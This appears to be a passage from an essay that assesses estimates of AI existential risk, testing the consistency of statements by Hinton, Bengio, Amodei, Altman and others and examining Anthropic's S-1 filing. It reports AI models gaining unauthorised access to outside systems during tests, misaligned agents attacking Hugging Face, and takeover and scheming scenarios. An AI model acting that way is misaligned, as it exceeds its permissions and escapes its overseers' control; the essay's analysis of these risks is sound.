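An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps leaves out catastrophes that could happen without those steps. Carlsmith described his figure as a lower bound because AI could seize power without all six premises being true, and because he left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to do terrible harm. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* raises its estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 6% to 12% when it includes routes other than losing control of AI. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% likewise covers only misaligned AI, and he puts the risk of a disaster in which people misuse AI at 8%.

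A list of ways to survive has the opposite weakness, as the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. If the list leaves out a way to survive, the estimate of p(doom) will be too high. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which shares human goals. People might have no control over them, but each system might prevent the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a form of oversight. Dung answered that calling it oversight doesn't correct the estimate if nobody thought about such a world when estimating the chance that oversight would work. Adding a category for "any other way to survive" doesn't help either, since nobody can estimate the probability of something they haven't imagined.

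Dung's solution is to use both methods. A list of routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound on its probability, and a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful check, but even with complete lists, the bounds are reliable only if the probabilities of the individual steps are right.

A separate objection is that long chains of stages lower estimates, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 post about the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets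 implied 74%.

Yudkowsky identified three reasons people underestimate an outcome's probability when they multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to it. First, they find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. A candidate who has won four contests against expectations is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the fifth should rise sharply. Second, people forget that there may be several ways to reach the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who never goes above 80% for a single step will get at most about 33% from five steps and 11% from ten, even if the event is almost certain.

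Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog had multiplied five probabilities: 90% that humanity builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut it down after a near miss, and 80% that it can defeat them. He knew about the fallacy and replied that each figure already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. That answers the simplest version of the charge, but it is harder to know whether he adjusted the figures enough. If two approaches to alignment had failed, alignment would probably have turned out to be harder than he now expects, and near misses might be harder to notice as well.

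The bias can also make the risk look larger. Harms imagined someone who splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Although 99% sounds reassuring, this implies a 63% chance of doom. A long chain lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome needs every step to go its way, here survival. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a similar concern about Carlsmith's method. Carlsmith asked whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe, but he could have asked whether it would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. The reviewer thought Carlsmith's framing could lead readers to underestimate the risk.

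Still, multiplying probabilities is not a fallacy in itself. One of Yudkowsky's examples had been Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people so that future doctors can revive them) will work. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, arguing that it makes people think through what has to happen before a large and uncertain event. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, a forecaster from the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Carlsmith added that an estimate with few steps, or none, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

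Carlsmith also tried to test for the bias by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admitted that this was only mildly reassuring, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better test would be to ask people who had never seen the longer version.

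### A test for real inconsistency

Two statements by the same person conflict only if they concern the same event, period and conditions, and if the person has neither received new evidence nor announced a change of mind between them. To check this, a reader has to spell out what each statement leaves implicit. "I think we'll be fine" might become "the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is below 50%". Many apparent contradictions then disappear. For example, a person can recommend that everyone stop building AI and also predict that nobody will stop.

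Sometimes the reader must also work out what a statement implies. The imaginary researcher would contradict herself if she said there was a 30% chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence, a 50% chance that someone builds it within ten years, and a 5% chance that it will be built in that time and cause extinction. The first two figures multiply to 15%. Someone who gave extinction a 20% chance and existential catastrophe a 10% chance, over the same period and under the same conditions, would also contradict themselves, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

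Speakers often leave out too much for anyone to apply the test. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) objected to the term for this reason. If a speaker gives two figures without specifying what they refer to, the fair conclusion is that the speaker was unclear, and it would take more evidence to show that they were inconsistent.

People should also be free to change their minds, preferably with an explanation. Robins (2026) gave a good one in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, after his estimate rose from 3.38% the year before. New evidence about AI had raised his own model's result only from 37.5% to 42.2%. Most of the increase in his estimate came from a change of method. He had originally reduced the model's result more than tenfold to allow for several reasons for doubt, which he now thought was a mistake. Instead, he took a weighted average of his own model's result (40%) and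 the superforecasters' median of 0.88% (60%).

Robins's new method has a flaw, because the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not the event in his model. Readers can see the flaw because he explained how he got his number. If he hadn't, they might have assumed that AI had become five times as dangerous in a year.

New evidence justifies a change in someone's position only if it bears on the claim that changed. An AI system escaping its test environment would be a reason to raise an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI, but it would not explain why someone had stopped believing that governments could restrict the supply of chips.

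A speaker can be evasive without making contradictory statements. They may argue that AI will probably kill everyone and then, when a critic objects, defend only the statement that it could. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey. The two statements are consistent because the stronger entails the weaker, but it is a mistake to treat a successful defence of the weaker one as support for the stronger. A critic can ask whether the speaker still holds the stronger claim and what evidence supports it.

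## What researchers and campaigners have said

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In public statements since early 2023, he has described the chance that AI will wipe out or overpower humanity as "not inconceivable", 10%, 10 to 20%, more than 50% and "significant".

### Geoffrey Hinton's figures

In March 2023 Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked Hinton what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether it was possible to put a number on that. Hinton laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%, then added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." This is the weakest form of the claim that harm could occur. He then said that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe anyone out, and that he worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible. The post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full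 “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the exchange because news articles often left out the context. It concludes only that Hinton might or might not put the chance above 1% or 10%, and that he might have had a number he didn't want on the record.

In May 2023, Hinton told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, which he called "a huge risk too", as Fortune (2023) reported. Urgency depends on timing as well as size, so this comparison does not give a probability. Later that year he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that his main message was "enormous uncertainty" about what would happen next, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*.

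By 2024 Hinton was putting the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10%. That December, an interviewer on BBC Radio 4 asked whether he had changed his mind, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%". The Guardian reported in its headline that he had shortened the odds. His answer is consistent with no change of mind, since the range starts at his earlier figure, although its midpoint is 15%.

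The figure above 50% comes from a recorded talk, also from 2024. Hinton told his audience that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he found 10 to 20% plausible, and he thought humanity had a good chance of surviving. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only the "more than 50 percent" and omits the lower figure that followed.

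It isn't clear which of the two numbers Hinton believes. If he treats his colleagues' opinions as evidence, then 10 to 20% is his considered estimate, and the higher number is what his own reasoning suggests before he consults anyone. Suppose that his own reasoning gives 55% and that his colleagues average 5%. He would reach 15% by giving his own view a weight of one-fifth:

0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

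But Hinton's "I don't say that" sounds more like the words of someone who believes one number and publishes another. Either way, he disclosed both numbers and explained how they were related, so it would be unfair to accuse him of contradicting himself. His 10 to 20% already includes his colleagues' views, so anyone who averages it with their estimates counts those views twice.

In a 2025 interview with CBS, Hinton again gave a figure of 10 to 20%, this time as the probability of AI taking control. Fortune reported that he called the figure a "wild guess" and thought experts could agree only that the probability was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". Someone could accept his figure for a takeover and give a much lower one for extinction. Promoters tended to drop such qualifications. When Hinton appeared on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025, the producers titled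 the episode "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", according to the transcript on Singju Post. The description on Metacast's *Godfather of AI* includes the phrase "a real 20% chance AI could lead to HUMAN EXTINCTION", omitting the lower end of his range. In the interview itself, Hinton said the risk was real but its size was unknown.

The host of Keen On America, another podcast, by contrast took Hinton's 10 to 20% as an admission that he has no more idea than anyone else. That is too dismissive, because Hinton does rule out some numbers. On 9 September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% seemed a reasonable guess, that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, and that nobody knew how to calculate it. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports these remarks but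 wrongly credits Hubinger's figure to Coxon.

That is the most recent figure Hinton himself has given. In October, newspapers were still quoting his 10 to 20%. In November, when Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he gave no number but said there was "a significant chance of that". *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) also quotes him as saying that people could still do "a lot of things" to prevent it but were making far too little effort.

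| Date | Hinton's answer | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None stated |
| 2024 | More than 50%, or 10 to 20% allowing for others' opinions | The "existential threat" | None stated |
| December 2024 | 10 to 20% | Human extinction | Thirty years |
| 2025 | 10 to 20%, a "wild guess" | AI takes control | None stated |
| September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
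| November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None stated |

The event and the period vary so much that hardly any two of these answers could contradict each other. The table may also obscure a real change in Hinton's estimate. At a constant rate, 10 to 20% over thirty years is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, whereas 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year. If Hinton was accepting Hubinger's ten-year period along with the number, his estimate of the yearly risk had grown by a factor of between 1.4 and 3, while the headline figure had stayed the same or fallen. He told Newsnight that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, but he didn't explain what had changed his mind.

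### Hinton on whether anyone can stop it

Hinton's remarks about stopping AI are harder to reconcile. In a talk that MIT Sloan reported, he called the development of AI "just inevitable" under capitalism and competition between countries. He then said that an AI takeover would be bad for everyone, so people "ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it". On the podcast One Decision, he said he saw no chance "that we'll stop the development of AI" and that the only hope was to make a superintelligent AI benevolent. The New Yorker gave an interview with him a title to the effect that it was far too late to stop artificial intelligence. In it he sympathised with people who wished AI would go away, but said "it's not going to happen" because the technology is so useful.

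In Hinton's remarks, "it" can mean AI development or an AI takeover. He thinks that people will go on developing AI but may be able to stop it from taking over. He expects governments to cooperate against a takeover because none of them wants one, but he told Newsnight he was unsure whether they would act in time. His argument that development will continue is weaker if "AI" includes superintelligence. The benefits he mentions, such as those in medicine, explain why nobody will give up AI altogether, but a country could keep its diagnostic software and still agree not to build anything much cleverer than people.

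Hinton has also become more interested in slowing development down. In September 2026 he briefed US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton thought the companies' calls for a slowdown were better than nothing but not enough, and that he wanted independent evaluators to test models. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Two months later Kennedy described him as firmly in favour of slowing AI down fast. That description fits awkwardly with the steering wheel comparison, but the comparison was about the purpose of regulation, and a government can require tests that delay a model without intending to stop its development.

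His account of the danger has also changed. In the 2023 interview he talked mostly about what President Putin might do with AI. By September 2026 he was stressing that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" even without a malicious user. His example was a system told to reduce carbon dioxide, which might conclude that the simplest way was to remove the people producing it. He added that a really clever system would realise nobody meant this, but he still worried that it would take control because that is an efficient way to get things done.

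### Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, said in 2023 that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also quotes him asking people to convince him that he didn't need to worry, and saying that nobody had. "Catastrophic" may cover much more than extinction, so his 20% and Hinton's 20% are not necessarily estimates of the same outcome.

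In October 2026 Bengio and Hinton signed a letter with about 400 other scientists that is much easier to check. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, they want a new international organisation that would record containment failures and write rules for containing any model capable of hacking. The attack on Hugging Face is enough reason to support that, even for someone who has no estimate of p(doom).

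Hendrycks, whose p(doom) went from about 20% to above 80% in two years, passes the test because he announced the change, but the change was very large. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so to justify the change he would need evidence sixteen times as likely to appear in a world heading for doom as in one that is not. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those two years and showed that AI was advancing quickly. It is much less clear that they were such strong evidence about whether it would end in doom.

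### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Hundreds of researchers and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

"Mitigating" means making something less severe or less likely, so anyone who signs is assuming that people can do something about the risk, but not that they can remove it. "The risk" implies that a risk exists but doesn't indicate its size. "Extinction" is narrower than existential catastrophe. "From AI" is broad enough to cover both a superintelligence with the wrong aims and a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

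"Should be" makes the sentence a recommendation rather than a forecast. The recommendation is modest, because the world can have several global priorities at once. The signers don't propose a pause, a treaty or a budget. "Alongside" could mean that the risk from AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list.

Readers also can't work out a probability from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics are certain to recur but very unlikely to kill everyone, and nobody knows the chance of a nuclear war. These risks resemble extinction from AI mainly in the scale of the possible harm. An honest signer must still think the risk is large enough to deserve priority, but even a very low probability could be enough when the harm is so severe.

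People with very different estimates of the risk could sign the same statement because it didn't mention a number. Legg had once given his estimate as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Bengio put the risk at about 20%, Kokotajlo at 70%, and Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, above 80%. Kokotajlo called people who put the risk below about 20% "very unreasonable", yet he could sign the same statement as them. Someone at 3% might sign because the outcome was so severe, and Hendrycks because he thought it both severe and likely. Signatories could also disagree about whether the harm could be prevented. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, signed, and in the same year wrote that nobody had a way to control a superintelligent AI and called for research to find one.

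No one could honestly sign the statement if they thought the probability of extinction was negligible or saw no point in trying to reduce it. Someone who accepts the risk but thinks that attention to it distracts from present harms would also have to refuse, as some of the statement's critics did. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts took extinction seriously in 2023, but no evidence that they thought it likely.

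### The charge that campaigners retreat to a weaker claim

Critics sometimes accuse campaigners of a motte-and-bailey, in which they defend only a weak claim but get public credit for a strong one without having to support it. For example, when a sceptic asks for evidence that AI will probably kill everyone, a campaigner can reply that nobody can rule it out, or that hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction. The sceptic doesn't dispute that statement. But people can say with as little evidence that aliens, the genetic engineering of humans or large-scale cloning might be dangerous, and nobody would halt an industry on those grounds.

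Critics also complain that it is unclear what the strong claim depends on. Some campaigners say that technical arguments support it. One is the counting argument, which holds that training is likely to produce an AI that schemes against its developers because so many of the goals it might acquire would lead it to scheme. If a critic refutes this argument and the campaigner remains just as confident, the argument was probably never the reason for the campaigner's belief, and the critic still doesn't know what the reason is.

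Campaigners are many people, and only an individual can retreat from one claim to another. This partly answers the charge that campaigners do so. If Hendrycks calls doom likely and a colleague calls it possible, neither has retreated. Joint statements are also bound to be weak, because all the signers have to accept the wording. Legg, and probably Bengio, would not have signed a sentence containing the word "likely". The charge is fair only against someone who uses the agreed sentence to defend a private estimate that most of the other signers would reject.

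*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* could leave a hurried reader thinking that the experts it lists agree with the book it supports. The book's title predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, while the experts' estimates are often around 20%. However, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to take the numbers as reports of "a genuine emergency", and warn that the numbers may be nowhere near the truth. Estimates of 20% support the claim that there is an emergency, but the book has to rely on its own arguments to show that catastrophe is nearly certain.

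The complaint about technical arguments is less persuasive. A farmer who knows the valley and sees the river rising can have good reason to expect a flood without knowing any hydrodynamics. Similarly, someone might expect trouble from AI simply because people would be sharing the world with something cleverer than themselves. That reason is legitimate but much vaguer, so a campaigner who relies on it should be less confident.

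The critics' description also leaves out the view of many prominent researchers that the probability is 10 to 20%, which is much more than a bare possibility but well short of "likely". Hinton defended this estimate in October 2026 after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and that the 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also called predictions of doom "hurtful". Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

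Hinton did not give up the claim that the risk is large, because his bus comparison repeats the 10%. The first half of his answer does sound like a retreat, since a probability is a kind of prediction. Huang had a point about the lack of a scientific basis, which Hinton had more or less conceded by calling his figure a wild guess. Hinton has also made bad forecasts, most famously in 2016, when he expected AI to replace radiologists within about five years. His forecast of extinction cannot have failed yet, because the period it covers is not over.

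### Whether insiders soften their words

Coxon, by contrast, accused many executives and senior researchers of toning down in public a fear they express in private. If he is right, campaigners who sound extreme may be stating a view that many of these people share.

Nate Soares had made a related argument in a 2025 post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people who work on AI, including those in policy, to say what they believe about the danger without embarrassment. In his experience, listeners tend to take the danger seriously if the speaker does, and to treat it as absurd if the speaker seems ashamed to mention it.

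Soares's advice to show courage is sound as a rule about honesty, but people can easily mistake it for a rule to sound alarmed. Soares thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so for him courage means making a very strong claim. A researcher who thinks the chance is 3% follows the same advice by saying 3%, even to colleagues who would prefer a higher number. If only the most worried people follow the advice, the public will get a less accurate picture of what researchers believe.

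Coxon's charge depends largely on his own testimony. He had little financial reason to invent it. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* also quotes him as saying that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" as expecting "the potential for human extinction". That limits the charge, because people who say such things publicly are not hiding the possibility, though they might be hiding how likely they think it is.

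Hinton is the clearest example of a researcher who has admitted to giving a lower figure for the risk than his own. In a 2024 talk, he said that he usually did this, out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. That is a better reason than wanting to seem reasonable, but the public still heard the lower number. His refusal to give any number in 2023 may have had the same cause, or it may equally have been ordinary caution from someone who had only recently begun to worry.

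Researchers' statements can also vary for other reasons. Hinton's estimate of the time remaining fell as AI improved. He also chooses arguments to suit his listeners, and noticed that senators responded well when he compared regulating AI to testing medicines. Changing the argument is harmless as long as the claim stays the same. When Leike was at OpenAI, he accepted a range of 10 to 90% for his p(doom). That range may accurately reflect how little he thought anyone could know, though it sounds evasive.

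Some critics suspect that insiders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, whereas Coxon alleged that they understate it in public. Insiders' private estimates of the risk should be lower than their public ones if the critics are right, and higher if Coxon is. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies, with the event and period specified, would test this better than anyone's account of private conversations.

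## What the heads of AI companies have said

The heads of AI companies are the insiders most suspected of exaggerating the danger, because they gain the most if investors and governments believe that AI is immensely powerful. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, have each talked about the dangers of AI for roughly a decade while helping to build it. Between them, they have made all three claims.

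| Date | Speaker | Statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | The risk is large |
| May 2015 | Altman | It is "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI | Nobody can stop AI from being built |
| March 2024 | Musk | The chance that AI ends humanity is about 10 or 20% | The risk is large |
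| 2025 | Amodei | There is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | The risk is large |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" | Nobody can stop powerful AI from being built |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet | Harm could occur |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" | Nobody can halt the building of AI |
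| November 2026 | Altman and Greg Brockman | Even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" | People might be unable to stop a finished system |

Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton about the risk, so the two men's figures are closer to one estimate than to two independent ones. He added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

Musk's positions on what to do have varied more, though they could all fit a single estimate of the risk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. When he launched his company xAI that July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. In October 2025 he gave a one-word endorsement to David Sacks, a White House adviser who was attacking Anthropic's lobbying on safety, as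 Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. On 12 September 2026 he quoted Amodei's call for a slowdown and wrote "Dario is right".

### Altman's two statements about control

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also backed Amodei that day, writing that "we need to pace the frontier". In November he told the New York Times that control over the future could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* reports that he and Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed about the risks and safeguards.

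In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The two statements are compatible if AI can become smarter without becoming superintelligent, or if safeguards come first. Altman and Brockman asked every leading laboratory to make the same commitment, which would be pointless if nobody could prevent superintelligence from being built. In 2015 Altman thought that nobody could stop AI. He may have changed his mind since, or he may have been referring to AI in general rather than superintelligence.

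Altman and Brockman also go further than Hubinger and Christiano, who worried about losing control of superintelligence that nobody had managed to align. Altman and Brockman think a system "vastly beyond our understanding" might escape human control even if its aims were exactly right. If so, solving alignment would not be enough, which explains why they proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

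The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, called this a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". Downes is probably right if each laboratory judges its own safeguards, but a limit that can rise is still a limit if somebody outside the company can refuse to raise it.

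### Amodei's 25% and his two essays

Amodei's "really, really badly" is vaguer than Hubinger's "all humans" and could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or perhaps a severe economic collapse. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10 to 25% and defines the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity. That makes the number sound like a forecast of extinction, but Amodei's phrase does not establish that he meant extinction.

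In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. This is consistent with his 25% if that figure also covers futures in which people choose badly. For example, if "very small" means 2% and careless development carries a 50% risk, a total of 25% would mean he thinks good and bad choices are about equally likely.

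In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei imagined a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worried that in 6 to 12 months they could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to grow after that if AI became more powerful without guardrails. Berkowitz grouped this narrower warning with "doom scenarios" and gave only the earlier date, six months.

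Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. Both developments are relevant to whether researchers need more time and could use it well. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

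Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible", but most of his reasons are about why it would be undesirable. He argues that AI will bring great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Only the last reason bears on feasibility, and it assumes that those states would refuse to stop. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks that at least his own company can stop.

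### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to these risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Shareholders can sue if a company omits a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include even remote ones. Listing a risk is therefore evidence of little more than that the company considers it possible.

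The filing discusses concerns that advanced AI, without enough safeguards and oversight, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan notes that Anthropic also acknowledged such concerns "within our organization". The filing's sentence gives no probability, so an investor who read only that sentence could not tell whether the chief executive put the risk at one in a thousand or one in four. Amodei gave a number in his interview without attaching a condition, but the two statements don't conflict.

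Much of the rest concerns harm to the company. Anthropic told investors that it could face regulation or damage to its reputation if models improve too quickly for its safety measures. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's admission that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

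In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He also found a sharper contrast between the filing and Amodei's essays. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A company can honestly say both only if it expects some agreement or law to hold its rivals back as well. Without one, Anthropic would have to give up either its business plan or the caution Amodei called for.

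### The argument that "better that we build it"

People who fear AI and build it anyway usually defend themselves with an argument in four steps:

1. AI is dangerous.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. A careful builder is better than a careless one.
4. So we should build it.

In a May 2015 email to Musk, which Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public, Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop AI and suggested that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The two founded OpenAI with several others that December. Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

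The second step is a version of the claim that nobody can stop AI from being built, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Let s be the probability that others build dangerous AI if the careful company stays out, and r₀ the probability of catastrophe if they do. Let r₁ be the probability of catastrophe if the careful company joins in, assuming that someone is then certain to build it. Joining reduces the risk only if:

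r₁ < s × r₀

Suppose the careful company would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Joining is clearly worthwhile if others are certain to build AI anyway, but if the chance that they would is less than 75%, joining makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the company is careful.

The third step holds only if people can control what they build. If nobody could control a superintelligence, a careful builder would do no better than a careless one. The argument therefore combines pessimism that people can stop construction with optimism that they can control the result. Yudkowsky and Soares believe almost the reverse. Altman and Brockman have weakened the claim about control by conceding that even perfect alignment might not keep a vastly superior system under control.

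Altman and Amodei now say that companies and governments could slow AI down together. This contradicts the claim that others will race ahead whatever anyone does, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that others will carry on if one company stops alone. The weaker claim is enough to justify staying in business while there is no agreement, but not to justify treating an agreement as hopeless. A company that relies on it should accept limits as soon as its rivals do.

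Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, American companies could together spend nine months on safety, and after that the old argument would apply again with China as the careless builder. An agreement with China would remove this limit. Amodei wants the United States to seek one, though he expects it to be hard to verify. He could fairly argue that a country has less reason to cheat on a short delay than on a complete halt, so even if a delay is feasible, a halt may not be.

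He also rejects the crudest form of the argument, that a careful company must simply build the technology first. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt responsible practices that other companies then copy. He encourages this partly by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. If he is right, a careful company lowers the risk from its rivals' systems as well as its own.

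Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that this makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed. Their underlying disagreement is about how far good practice can reduce the risk. Amodei thinks it can make the risk very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

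### Charges of regulatory capture and marketing

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Axios noted that both sides could be accused of hypocrisy, because Sacks and several of his colleagues came from wealthy technology interests and Anthropic was raising billions of dollars to advance the technology it feared.

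Amodei responded with a statement about "inaccurate claims", in which he agreed with Vice President Vance that people should maximise the helpful uses of AI and minimise the harmful ones. The statement was politically shrewd but barely addressed the question about motives. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the investment firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He also had an interest, because Greylock had invested in Anthropic, as he acknowledged.

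Sacks renewed his criticism in September 2026, telling CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic". He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company could be sincere about the risk and still wait for a common rule, if it believes that slowing down alone would just hand the lead to less careful rivals.

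His reply to Amodei's second essay was more substantial. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that safety rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that developers of small custom models can't. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford a $10 million annual audit, but one with $5 million in revenue could not.

Legislators can address this objection by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major laboratory to support, applies its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and alter. Exempting the developers of these models leaves that danger unaddressed, while including them imposes the costs that Sacks described.

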